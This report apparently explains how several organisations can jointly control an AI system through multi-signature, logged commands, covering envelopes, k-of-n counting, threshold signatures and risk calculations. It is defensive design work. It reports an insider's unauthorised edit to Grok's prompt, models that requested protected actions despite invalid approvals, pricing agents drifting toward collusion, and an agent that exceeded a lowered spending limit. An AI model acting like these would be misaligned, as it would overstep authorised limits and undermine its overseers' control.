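# Signed and notarised commands for AI systems controlled by several organisations

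## What a notarised command is and why several organisations would need one

A notarised command is an instruction to a machine that comes with proof of who approved it and leaves a record that none of the approvers can secretly alter. The proof is a set of digital signatures, which the machine checks before it acts. A party other than the one that gave the order keeps the record, much as a notary keeps a copy of a deed. The combination matters when several organisations jointly control one AI system and none wants to rely on another's word about what happened.

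Suppose five organisations, A to E, jointly control an AI system in a data centre. They might be companies that pooled their money to build it, or governments that agreed to supervise it together. They send it three kinds of command. A start command begins a workload, such as training a new model. A rule change alters the system's operating limits, such as how much computing power one job may use. A stop command halts the system. Each of the five is a controlling organisation, meaning that its approval counts towards a command. The receiver is the machine that checks a command and then obeys or refuses it. In this example, a start command needs approval from any three of the five.

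### One password, one key

Most computer systems have an administrator account, and whoever enters its password can do everything. If the five organisations share one password, any employee or thief who knows it can start, alter or stop the system alone. The log will record when the administrator account was used but not which organisation used it, and anyone using the account can often edit the log.

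A single signing key is somewhat better, because the receiver rejects any command not signed with it, and a forger without the key can't produce a valid signature. But if only A holds the key, only A can command the system. If all five organisations hold copies, a signature doesn't show which of them signed, and anyone who steals a copy can produce signatures indistinguishable from genuine ones.

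Insiders have already changed the rules of a live AI system on their own. In February 2025 an xAI employee edited the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and did so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). In May, at around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again to dictate an answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review. The company promised checks to stop staff from altering prompts without review,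 but it did not identify the employee, WSVN reported.

The May case fits the present problem well, although only one company controlled Grok and nobody stole a key. Review was a rule for staff, but the live system evidently accepted an unreviewed prompt. Outsiders have only xAI's account of who did what, and organisations B to E would be in the same position if A were in xAI's place.

### One command, from draft to record

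If A wants to start a training run, its staff write the command as a small file that specifies the workload, the machine, the limits and a deadline for starting, such as noon tomorrow. The training code is too large to include, so the file contains its hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from data of any length. Changing one character of the code gives a quite different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second program with the same hash. If B runs the formula on its own copy of the code and gets the same hash, it can be sure that A means the same program. The file also contains a nonce, a value that A will use only once. Without it, someone who had copied last month's start command could reuse it.

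A now signs the file. It has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. A formula produces the digital signature from the file and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact file, but nobody without the private key can make one that fits. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from the US standards agency NIST, a signature exposes unauthorised changes, authenticates the signer, and lets the recipient show a third party that the signer made it. A password can't provide that last kind of proof, because any machine that receives a password can then use it, whereas receiving a signature doesn't enable a machine to make another. Signing does not hide the file's contents, and IEEE's *Digital signatures* points out that secrecy needs separate encryption.

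A public key is just a number, so the receiver needs a way to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement that a given key belongs to organisation B, signed by an authority the receiver already trusts. The receiver then depends on that authority, since whoever runs it could certify an impostor's key under B's name.

B and D review the command and add their signatures to the same file. The receiver confirms that three different organisations have signed, that the nonce is new and that the deadline has not passed, then starts the run.

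As long as somebody keeps the file, the three signatures prove that someone used the keys of A, B and D. They do not prove when the keys were used, or whether anyone signed other commands that have not been disclosed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for AI chips that enforce rules on their own use, notes that showing a signature proves that someone signed a rule update, but proving that nobody signed one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key.

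An append-only log deals with part of this. It is a list that accepts new entries and uses hashes to make its current state depend on every earlier entry, so anyone who recorded an earlier state can detect a later deletion or rewrite. The log also adds its own timestamp to each entry. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* for relying on that timestamp, rather than the signer's, when deciding whether a signature was made before or after a key was stolen. A thief can write any date into a message but cannot backdate its entry in the log.

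Who writes the entry matters as much as how the log works. Figuera objects that the AI agent, or the company running it, currently produces the record of its own conduct. He proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and publishes it in encrypted form. He traces the principle back to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, in which named third parties used their seals to witness the agreement. In the data centre, the receiver would sign a receipt for each command and send it to a log outside the control of A to E. That makes it hard for B to deny an approval later. It gives less protection against whoever controls the receiver. If A owns the building and has tampered with the machine, a correctly signed receipt can describe a run that never took place.

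### Who signed, with what authority, and was it right?

A valid signature is mainly evidence that B signed the command. People can easily conclude more from it, but whether B had the authority to approve the command and whether the command is a good one are separate questions.

A valid signature shows only that whoever signed had the private key. NIST defines non-repudiation, the property that stops a signer from disowning a signature, in terms of an entity "in possession of the private key". If a thief signs with B's key, the signature passes as B's, and B has to show by other means that it lost control of the key.

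A signature's authority depends on rules that the receiver must hold in advance. B's genuine signature may count towards a stop but not towards a rule change, or may count only alongside two others. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a signature is genuine from whether it carries authority, using the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One compromised signer can produce a formally valid false approval if the rule requires one signature, but two must be compromised if it requires two of three. These numbers hold only if the keys are independently controlled and the remaining signers refuse to endorse claims they have no grounds for.

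To test where the check should be done, Zhu and colleagues also gave four language models invalid approvals in made-up tasks and recorded whether each model requested the protected action anyway. Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. Ordinary software verified the signatures before acting, so none of the requests went through. That result follows from the design and is little evidence of how the software would withstand an attack. The useful finding is the difference among the models, which is a reason not to leave the check to a model's judgement.

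Signature checks cannot answer the last question. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, describes a signed record of human decisions on whether a halted AI agent may resume, and notes that a key holder can sign a malicious decision and have it verify. The holder cannot then plausibly deny signing it, unless the key was stolen. If A, B and D all mistakenly approve a rule change that removes a limit the system badly needed, the receiver will apply it, and the log will accurately record their approvals.

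### Two kinds of joint control

In the running example, several organisations must approve each command to a single system. That system has one set of rules about whose approval counts, and the five organisations together can order it to do anything it is able to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a reason why states might want this. If AI chips accepted new rules only with agreed signatures, each state would keep some lasting say over how the technology is used. A militarily strong state that was falling behind in AI would then feel less pressure to use its military advantage while it still had one.

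In the other arrangement, each organisation runs its own AI agents, so there is no central system to command. Agents are programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps, and here they deal with one another in a shared environment such as an online marketplace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, calls this federated governance, in which the organisations share a common framework but no single one governs the full system. The framework consists of an agreement on matters such as liability and disputes, and shared technology such as message formats and identity systems. Federated governance lies between singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent, and open environments, where the agents have no common framework.

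No participant controls the whole system. Organisation A can inspect, restrict and switch off its own agents, but it cannot look inside organisation B's. Each organisation keeps its own logs and identity records, which are not linked unless somebody builds a way to link them. Once A's agent has committed A to a deal, A cannot reverse it alone. Some failures also arise only when agents interact, so a participant watching its own agent may see nothing wrong. For example, pricing agents can settle on high prices without any instruction to collude.

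Reid and colleagues illustrate the loss of reach with a hypothetical purchase. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then notices the error during the negotiation and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. If this happened inside one company, the company could fix the bug and cancel the transaction.

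Signed commands therefore serve different purposes in the two settings. Three of the five can start the data centre's workload through one receiver, while in the marketplace a stop command from A halts only A's agents. The marketplace most needs an audit trail that crosses organisational boundaries. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, a tamper-evident log, and records that each participant signs for its own part. They add that such a signature commits the participant to its version of events but does not prove that the action happened.

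### How far practice has got

The components needed for notarised commands already exist. NIST issued the current edition of its signature standard in February 2023, and software already uses public append-only logs. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that used joint approval by organisations that do not fully trust each other on a live AI system.

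Google DeepMind wanted to keep the inner workings of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite secret. Two outside evaluators, the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, wanted to keep their test questions secret from Google. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory stays encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Each side requests a signed hash of the software running in the enclave, and supplies a fresh nonce so that the enclave cannot return an old answer. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer authenticates the signing key. Each side then uploads its code, reviews the other's with the secret portions blacked out, and sends its approval. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved. The party hosting the enclave can also switch it off,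 but has no other extra power.

This is real joint control of a start command, but only for a narrow job. Trust was also uneven, because AVERI accepted some proprietary Google code that it could not inspect, and Google's own services sign and verify the report on the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues describe no outside log of the approvals. They found that the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review, not computing. An earlier project in 2024 between Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

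Fernandez's prototype combines signatures from several people with an append-only log. None of 2,000 simulated attempts to pass a decision with one captured key succeeded, as one would expect, since the rule required two. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing an agent's task back to the human who authorised it, records the authorisation but does not enforce it, and leaves simultaneous approval by several people to a later version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is the most ambitious. It proposes tamper-proof chips whose rules anyone from the owner to a quorum of states might set, but several technical problems remain unsolved. According to Figuera, no service had adopted Sello in 2026. None of these projects combines enforced approval by several organisations with an outside record of their commands in an AI system in daily use.

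### Proof, availability and speed

A complete system has to provide proof, availability and speed, and these demands conflict. Proof requires signatures from organisations with separate staff and separate keys, and an outside record of every command, made before the machine acts on it. Availability means that a legitimate command still gets through when C's office is closed, D has lost its key or the log's server is down. Speed matters because some commands are worth little unless they arrive fast.

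If all five organisations must sign, a thief needs five keys, but one absent organisation can block every command. If the receiver waits for the log to confirm each entry, every command is recorded, but a fault in the log stops the data centre from acting on commands. Figuera's protocol avoids this wait by letting the service respond first and submit the receipt afterwards. Until it does, no outsider has any evidence of what the machine has done. Human review takes longer still, and Reid and colleagues, who recommend it for consequential actions, concede that it makes a system slower and harder to scale.

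The balance differs from command to command. A training run that will last for weeks can wait a day for its third signature, and a rule change probably should wait. It is harder to decide how many signatures a stop command should need. If it needs three, it may come too late, especially at night. If any one organisation can send it alone, a single insider at E can shut down a system that the other four depend on.

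## Protocol analysis of how a machine checks a jointly signed command

The five organisations decide how many signatures each kind of command requires, and the receiver applies their decision mechanically. It has only the command envelope, which is the signed data that arrive with the command, and the rules that the organisations stored in the receiver beforehand. It can't ask an organisation to clarify what it meant. Reading a protocol line by line shows which commands such a machine would accept, but not whether the machine is programmed correctly.

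### What goes into the envelope

Each approver signs the whole envelope, so changing any field invalidates the signatures. For A's start command it might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Start a training run with this code hash, on at most 2,000 chips | Someone wins approval for a small run and substitutes a large one |
| Target | Receiver 1, northern data centre | Someone presents the same approval to a second machine |
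| Issuer | Organisation A | An impostor passes off a draft as A's |
| Approvers | A, B and D | Someone combines B's signature with others that B did not expect |
| Nonce | A long random number | Someone sends the command again and starts a second run |
| Expiry | Noon tomorrow | Someone holds the command back and releases it weeks later |
| Rule version | 7 | A command drafted under old rules takes effect under new ones |

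An approval has to specify the exact action, because a vague one is easily applied to something the approver didn't intend. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), a proposal for industrial equipment, describes a case where an operator authorises a value of 80.0 but the machine receives 800.0, and another where someone uses an approval for control point PCV-12 on PCV-21. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents that delegate work to one another, prevents both with a single-use approval token that is valid for only one combination of action, target and parameters.

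The envelope also needs to list the approvers, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose B agrees to a run only because D's safety staff will also review it. If the envelope doesn't name D, A can take B's signature and get E to sign instead of D. The receiver then finds three valid signatures on the same action and has no basis for rejecting it. Naming the approvers prevents this, but if D is unavailable, B has to sign a new envelope.

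The rule version stops a failed command from becoming valid when the rules change. Suppose a command needs four signatures, collects three and fails. If the organisations later lowered the requirement to three, the command would become valid without anybody approving it again. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for certifying changes to computing infrastructure, prevents this by numbering the successive states of the system. The component that carries out changes rejects any approval whose number is out of date. It also recalculates who should have approved the change, so a corrupt intermediary can't present signatures from a group that suits it better.

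Other designers have arrived at much the same list. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), each approver signs a hash of the action, a reference to the policy in force, the intended audience, a validity period and its own nonce. A shared identifier links the approvals to one request.

### Turning the same command into the same bytes

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a command. A's software might write part of the command as `{"chips":2000,"site":"north"}` while B's writes `{"site":"north","chips":2000}`. The two mean the same thing, but their hashes differ, so B's signature on its version won't verify against A's. All five organisations therefore need the same rules for serialisation, the conversion of the fields into a string of bytes.

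If the same command produces different bytes, the receiver rejects something it should accept, which is a nuisance, but it is dangerous for different commands to produce the same bytes. For example, if a program simply joins the fields together, job 12 with a limit of 300 chips becomes `12300`, and so does job 1 with a limit of 2,300 chips. Anyone holding an approval for the 300-chip job can then use it for the 2,300-chip job.

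*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires a serialisation that never gives two different objects the same bytes. The serialisation fixes the order of the fields, labels each value with its type and allows only one way of encoding it. Every object also carries a tag for its kind and protocol version. Without this tag, a signature that B made to acknowledge a receipt might pass as B's signature on a permission if the two had the same layout.

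*ZeroGate* (2026) describes a working program along these lines. The program sorts the field names, keeps lists in their original order, and rejects values that the format can't represent faithfully, such as infinity. It then hashes the result and signs the hash together with a tag. To check a command, the verifier recomputes the hash, selects a trusted key from its own settings, confirms that the command names this key, and only then checks the signature. These conventions work within one program, but *ZeroGate* doesn't present them as a proven standard across programming languages, which a consortium would need if its members each wrote their own software.

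The organisations could avoid part of the problem by circulating A's original bytes for all of them to sign. Firmware, a device's built-in software, is easier to sign because it is already one fixed string of bytes. But each organisation's software must still interpret the bytes the same way. If a field appears twice, one program may take the first value and another the last, so B could approve a limit of 200 chips while the receiver applies 2,000.

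Units cause similar trouble. Das points out that 1.5 bar and 150 kPa are the same pressure, but a machine can treat them as the same command only if the policy converts them before hashing. In the data centre, "2,000" might mean chips to A and eight-chip servers to B.

Organisations can also sign identical bytes but understand them differently. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with fields such as "authorised" or "deadline", even when the organisations share a message format. A might set "authorised" to true when its finance department has approved the cost, while B takes it to mean that a safety review is complete. Both then sign the same bytes and every check passes. Nobody sees an error, because each side acts consistently on its own interpretation. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations define such terms in their agreement, test their systems together, and settle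 in advance how to resolve disputes over meaning. Replacing "authorised" with narrower fields, such as the date of B's safety review, would leave less to define.

The receiver has to use the signatures to work out whether a command is authorised. It should never take a field marked "authorised" as proof.

### Counting to three

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains a short algorithm for this, written for firmware updates to AI chips. It implements a k-of-n rule, under which at least k of n named organisations must sign. The algorithm receives the new firmware, a list of signatures with the name of each supposed signer, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then does the following:

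1. Hash the firmware.
2. Create an empty set for the names of valid signers.
3. Take the next signature, and skip it if the name is not on the authorised list.
4. Skip it if that signer is already in the set.
5. Look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it fits, add the signer to the set.
6. Accept the update as soon as the set contains k names. Otherwise return to step 3, and refuse the update if the signatures run out.

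Suppose the data centre uses the same procedure for a start command that needs signatures from three of the five organisations. Five signatures arrive, but A has sent its own twice and B's is damaged.

| Signature | Result | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | A |
| A again | Skipped as a duplicate | A |
| B | Fails the check | A |
| D | Valid | A, D |
| E | Valid, command accepted | A, D, E |

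The receiver counts names in a set, which can hold each name only once. If it counted valid signatures instead, it would have accepted the command one line earlier, after verifying signatures from only two organisations, and A could have approved the command alone by signing three times. Because the set already ignores repeated names, step 4 only saves the receiver from checking a signature that can't change the count.

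Step 4 skips only signers who have already supplied a valid signature, so B can still correct an invalid one. If the receiver gave each name a single attempt, anyone could shut B out by sending an invalid signature in B's name first. But an attacker can still send thousands of invalid signatures in B's name and make the receiver check them all. A practical version would limit the length of the list.

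The algorithm is reliable only if its list of signers is accurate. It treats two names as two signers, so a company registered under two names, with two keys, would count twice. The list and the value of k must also come from the receiver's own storage. If they came with the command, a forger could supply a list of invented organisations, or set k to one.

The signature check returns only yes or no, and it stops at the kth valid signature. If k is three and all five organisations sign, it does not check the last two signatures. That is enough to decide whether to install an update, but not to prove later who approved it. A receiver that has to issue a record should check every signature and return the signers' names.

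A plain count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of approver. *EP Multi-Party Quorum* (Schrock, 2026) counts separate signatures on one action hash too, but adds a list of roles, a time limit for collecting the approvals and, where needed, a fixed order. A rule change could then require an engineer's approval followed by a safety officer's, whereas a plain count would accept three engineers. *Technical Options* allows for requiring more signatures to replace the whole system than to adjust one setting within an agreed range. The next section covers the mathematics of how large k should be for each.

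### Making sure a command works only once

The signatures in that algorithm cover only the firmware. There is no nonce, expiry date or target, so a data centre that used the algorithm unchanged would have no defence against replayed commands.

For firmware this is a smaller problem than it looks. Chips can have rollback protection, which *Technical Options* discusses separately from the algorithm: the chip stores a version number and refuses older software. Installing the same version twice does little harm. Starting the same training run twice could tie up the data centre for weeks, so the receiver needs a longer procedure:

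1. Read the envelope, and refuse it if a field is missing or malformed.
2. Confirm that the target is this receiver and that the rule version is current.
3. Confirm that the expiry time has not passed.
4. Confirm that the nonce is not on the list of used nonces.
5. Look up who may approve this kind of command and how many must do so.
6. Hash the whole envelope and count the valid signatures, confirming that they include every approver it names.
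7. Write the nonce to permanent storage, then carry out the command.

The receiver records the nonce in the last step, just before acting on the command. If it recorded the nonce at step 4, an outsider who had seen a draft could send an unsigned copy and use up the nonce before the real command arrived. If it recorded the nonce after acting, a power cut between the two would leave the command usable a second time. With the order used here, a power cut may waste a valid command, and the organisations then have to sign another. For a training run, this is better than risking that the same command is carried out twice.

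The expiry time also keeps the list of nonces short. Once a command has expired, step 3 will reject it anyway, so the receiver can delete its nonce. The defence therefore depends on the receiver's clock, because anyone who can set it back can replay an old command whose nonce has been deleted.

With a counter, the receiver would not need a clock. It would remember the number of the last command and accept only the next one. But A and C might both draft command 42, and the receiver would reject one of the commands. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of AI agents that send blockchain transactions, notes that such collisions happen by accident when several parties share a counter and that attackers can make them worse.

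The survey also recommends commands that are safe to repeat, such as "set position to X" instead of "increase by X". The organisations could write "set the limit to 2,000 chips" instead of "raise the limit by 500". Repeating the first command immediately would have no further effect. But if they later lowered the limit to 1,000, resending the old command would raise it back to 2,000, so even these commands need a nonce.

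### One signature made by several organisations

So far each organisation has produced its own signature. With a threshold signature, A, B and D instead produce one signature together, which the receiver checks as if it came from a single signer. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024; RFC 9591) specifies a well-known way of doing this. It is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, not a standard.

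The five organisations have one private key between them, and each holds only a share of it, which is a point on a secret curve. For a 3-of-5 rule the curve is a quadratic, f(x), and the private key is its value at zero. A's share is f(1), B's is f(2), and so on up to f(5) for E. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three shares determine the key, while any two are compatible with every possible key.

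In a toy example with f(x) = x² + 2x + 7, the private key is 7, and the shares of A, B and D are 10, 15 and 31. Multiplied by the weights 8/3, −2 and 1/3 respectively, the shares add up to 7. The weights depend only on who takes part. Real keys work the same way, but the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number.

If the organisations combined their shares of the signing key, the whole key would exist in one place and someone could steal it. FROST avoids this by combining pieces of a signature instead of the shares. A coordinator passes messages between the organisations and doesn't need to know any secrets.

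1. In the first round, A, B and D each choose two secret random numbers and send the coordinator public values derived from them, called commitments.
2. In the second round, the coordinator sends each of them the command and everyone's commitments. Each checks the command, computes a signature share and returns it.
3. The coordinator adds the three signature shares and tests the total against the group's public key.

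Each signature share has the form r + c × w × s, where r comes from the participant's random numbers, w is its weight and s is its key share. The number c is a hash of the command, the group's public key and the combined commitments, so it is the same for every participant. When the coordinator adds the signature shares, the weighted key shares add up to the private key, just as 10, 15 and 31 gave 7. The total is R + c × K, where R is the sum of the random parts and K is the private key. A single signer holding K would produce a signature of the same form, so software that checks Ed25519, a common type of signature, can check the FROST version without modification.

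Separate signatures are easier to collect than a FROST signature. A can sign on Monday and B on Tuesday, and neither has to store temporary data afterwards. In FROST, each participant has to respond twice and store its random numbers between the rounds. It must then delete them, because reusing them can let other participants recover its key share. If D takes part in the first round and then disappears, the attempt fails and A and B have to start again with C or E. Separate signatures from A and B would still be valid, provided the envelope did not name D. Connolly and colleagues mention an additional protocol, ROAST, that handles absent or disruptive participants.

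The bigger difference is that separate signatures show in the command itself who signed it, while a combined signature does not. A combined signature from A, B and D looks just like one from C, D and E. During signing, the coordinator can test each share to find out who sent a bad one, and it could keep the shares as a record of who took part. But the organisations would then depend on the coordinator to keep that record, and the specification provides the test for finding faulty participants, not for settling disputes years later.

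To check separate signatures, the receiver has to store five public keys and a value of k for each kind of command. With FROST it stores only one public key, because the rule is built into the way the shares were made. That is convenient for a very simple device, but the receiver can't confirm that the rule is three of five and not two of five. If rule changes need four approvals, the organisations must create a second key with its own set of shares. Removing B is also harder with FROST, because any three old shares keep working for as long as the receiver accepts the old group key. With separate signatures, the receiver deletes B's public key.

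An attacker who controls the coordinator and two participants still can't forge a 3-of-5 signature, which is as much protection as separate keys give. That protection depends on how the shares are generated. Connolly and colleagues leave share generation out of the main specification and describe one method in an appendix, in which a trusted dealer creates the key, hands out the shares and deletes the original. If A were the dealer and kept a copy of the key, A could sign alone and nobody could tell. The organisations can instead generate the shares jointly without a dealer, but this requires another protocol.

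A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also break FROST. *Technical Options* recommends signatures that would resist such an attack, because AI might speed up the development of quantum computers. Separate signatures are the better choice for five organisations that want to prove who ordered what. Threshold signatures reduce storage and message size, which a later section measures, but the saving is small with only five signatures. FROST makes more sense when the receiver can hold only one key or when the approvers want to hide their identities from outsiders.

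### Officers who approve and machines that sign

When organisation B signs a command, people inside B first decide whether to approve it, and then a machine uses B's key. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps for company payments. A company may require two officers to approve a transfer, while the digital wallet that sends the money requires some other number of machines, each holding a share of the key. The officers may have no key shares, and whoever runs the machines may have no right to approve payments. The paper concludes that a payment must satisfy both requirements.

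The same confusion could arise in the data centre. If the five organisations use FROST with one signing server each, three servers can produce a valid signature, so an administrator with access to three could sign a command that no officer has seen. A run approved by all five boards would not start if the servers were offline. The receiver checks only the signature, which doesn't show whether officers approved the command.

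To link the two steps, Tacl and colleagues have every officer approve the same hash of the transaction. The system then issues a short-lived, single-use credential. The wallet recomputes the hash from the transaction it is about to sign and stops if the hashes differ. In a jointly controlled system, each organisation's server should make this check itself. If only the coordinator did it, anyone who took over the coordinator could get honest servers to sign anything. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that participants check what they sign.

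Executives of ChainIT, which wants to sell this kind of control, wrote the paper, and they don't claim that every component is available yet. The distinction doesn't depend on the product.

### Authority that the machine uses up

Factories and power grids have a similar problem, because many of their machines obey any command that arrives from the right part of the network. *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) proposes an envelope for commands that AI agents and other software send to such equipment. The envelope holds up to five items, called bindings, and the number required depends on which of three risk classes the command falls into.

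| Binding | Content | Observe | Adjust | State-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which software sent the command | Required | Required | Required |
| Principal reference | The person or organisation it acts for | Optional | Required | Required |
| Authorisation grant | A signed permission naming the equipment, operation, agent and expiry | Optional | Required | Required |
| Binding moment | A named person's signature on this exact action | Optional | Recommended | Required |
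| Audit record | A signed entry in an append-only log | Required | Required | Required |

Observe covers readings, if the operator chooses to include them. Adjust covers changes within a range that the operator has declared safe. State-change covers anything with consequences for safety or reliability, such as opening a circuit breaker. The operator decides which commands belong in each class. In the data centre, checking the workload might count as Observe, moving a power limit within an agreed range as Adjust, and starting a training run as State-change. The proposal exempts safety functions such as emergency shutdowns, and a later section explains why.

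A grant is a standing permission, so a hijacked agent can use it for anything it covers until it expires or someone revokes it. The binding moment applies to a single action, and the agent can't forge it because it requires a signature made with a human's key. The receiver must verify that signature itself and may not rely on a message stating that someone approved. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge one remaining weakness, which is that the person may sign after seeing a misleading display of the command.

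Each approval works once, and the receiver keeps a record of the ones it has used. The newest version of the proposal requires this record to survive a restart, because otherwise every used approval would become valid again after a power failure, which is common in factories. It also requires a single checkpoint for each piece of equipment, because two checkpoints with separate records could each accept the same approval. A data centre with a thousand receivers would therefore have to send its commands through one gateway or address each command to one receiver.

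When the receiver forwards a command but can't tell whether it took effect, Morrison and Whiteside require it to report the outcome as unresolved. Reporting a refusal would be worse than reporting success, because a refusal implies that nothing reached the equipment. The approval still counts as used, and for a State-change a person must decide again before anyone retries.

The proposal requires one named person's approval and has no k-of-n rule. This is a large gap for A to E, who would have to add a count like the one described earlier. The audit record is also puzzling. The envelope has to carry the log entry before the receiver acts, but the entry is supposed to state what the receiver observed, which would seem to need a second entry afterwards.

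Das starts instead with the last software that can block a command before a valve or motor moves. A separate protected system examines the proposed command and issues an authority for it, which is valid for five seconds in his example. The final device then hashes the command it has received and compares the result with the authorised hash. It also checks that the authority names this device and has not expired or been used. If everything matches, it marks the authority as used and carries out the command in one indivisible step. If the authority is for 8.0 bar and the command is for 18.0, the device rejects the command. Where a command needs a second approver, a missing approval counts as a refusal.

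Checking a command at the last moment catches changes that an earlier check would miss. While the command waits in a queue, its permit may run out or an engineer may lock the equipment for repairs. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) extends the approach from industrial equipment to AI chips, a case close to the start command in the running example.

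Both industrial proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months, not standards. Morrison and Whiteside report that no interoperable implementations of their envelope exist. They have not yet fixed its overall format, so two companies that followed the draft might still be unable to read each other's commands.

Das also requires that nothing bypass the final device. If someone can reach the same valve through an older, unprotected connection, the operator must close that route or at least list it as an exception. A data centre has many such routes. For example, an administrator who can log in to the servers can start a job by hand without anybody's signature.

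## Mathematical analysis of how many organisations should have to sign

The five organisations have to weigh the risk of a forged command against the risk of a delayed one before they store a value of k in the receiver. They can calculate both risks.

### Forgery against delay

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one organisation's key in a given year, and the five thefts are independent, so that one theft makes another no more likely. The chance that a thief gets the keys of A and B but not the other three is then 0.05² × 0.95³, or about 0.2%. There are ten ways to choose two organisations from five, so the chance of losing exactly two keys is about 2%. Adding up all the cases with k or more stolen keys gives the binomial formula:

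P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Here p is the chance for one key and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i organisations from n. The same formula gives the chance that enough signers respond. The results below assume that each signer answers in time with probability 0.9.

| Signatures required (k) | Thief can forge a command within a year | Command gets through in time | Refusals that block a command |
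|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99.999% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59% | 1 |

The 5% and 90% are assumptions, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Requiring three signatures instead of one makes forgery about 200 times less likely and delays fewer than one command in a hundred. Requiring five makes forgery even less likely, but four commands in ten fail to get through.

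The table assumes that a thief can collect keys all year. If the organisations replaced their keys every month, and each replacement shut the thief out, the thief would have to steal three keys in the same month. The yearly chance of forgery under a 3-of-5 rule would fall from 0.12% to about 0.001%, with no loss of availability.

The best value of k depends on how much harm a forged command would do compared with a delayed one. Suppose the data centre receives 50 start commands a year. Requiring four signatures instead of three delays between three and four more of them each year, so the fourth signature is worthwhile only if a forged start would do over 3,200 times as much harm as a delayed one. If there are two rule changes a year, requiring a fourth signature delays one more of them about every seven years, and the threshold drops to about 130 times. Extra signatures are therefore easier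 to justify for rare commands than for frequent ones, even if a forgery of either would do the same harm.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) analyses a similar choice for someone who protects bitcoin with several keys. The owner loses the full value V if too few keys remain to spend the money, and has an even chance of losing it if both owner and thief have enough keys. If p and q here are the chances that the owner and the thief have enough keys, the expected loss is V(1 − p) + Vpq/2. Both chances fall as the required fraction of keys, τ = k/n, rises. If p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, the loss is smallest at τ = √((b − a)/(ab)). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, this is 0.77, and the nearest rule with five keys is 4-of-5.

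Ray and Saraswathi conclude that an owner who protects the keys better should require more signatures. This conclusion seems to depend on the curves they chose. In the binomial model, cutting the risk of theft from 5% to 1% makes the fourth signature much less worthwhile, because forgery under a 3-of-5 rule is already rare. The break-even ratio for start commands rises from 3,200 to about 370,000. In both models, more reliable signers justify a higher threshold.

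They also find that the best threshold can change over time. It should fall if the owner and the thief both gradually lose access to keys, and rise if the thief gains access faster than the owner loses it. The five organisations have less reason to plan for a falling threshold, because they can usually replace a lost key by agreement.

A plain count also treats all keys as equally safe. If E is careless and its key has a 30% chance of being stolen, the risk of forgery under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to 0.45%. Ignoring E and requiring three of the other four would cut the risk to 0.05%, but only 94.8% of commands would get through. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, prove that such trade-offs exist between any two rules that combine keys in different ways, except rules that always accept or always refuse. Each rule succeeds in some situation where the other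 fails, so nobody can rank them without estimating how likely each key is to be lost or stolen. They also found that a few easily lost keys, used in the right combination with safer ones, can make a cryptocurrency wallet far more secure. An unreliable sixth member might likewise be worth having, if the rule gave it a different role from the others.

### When one break-in yields several keys

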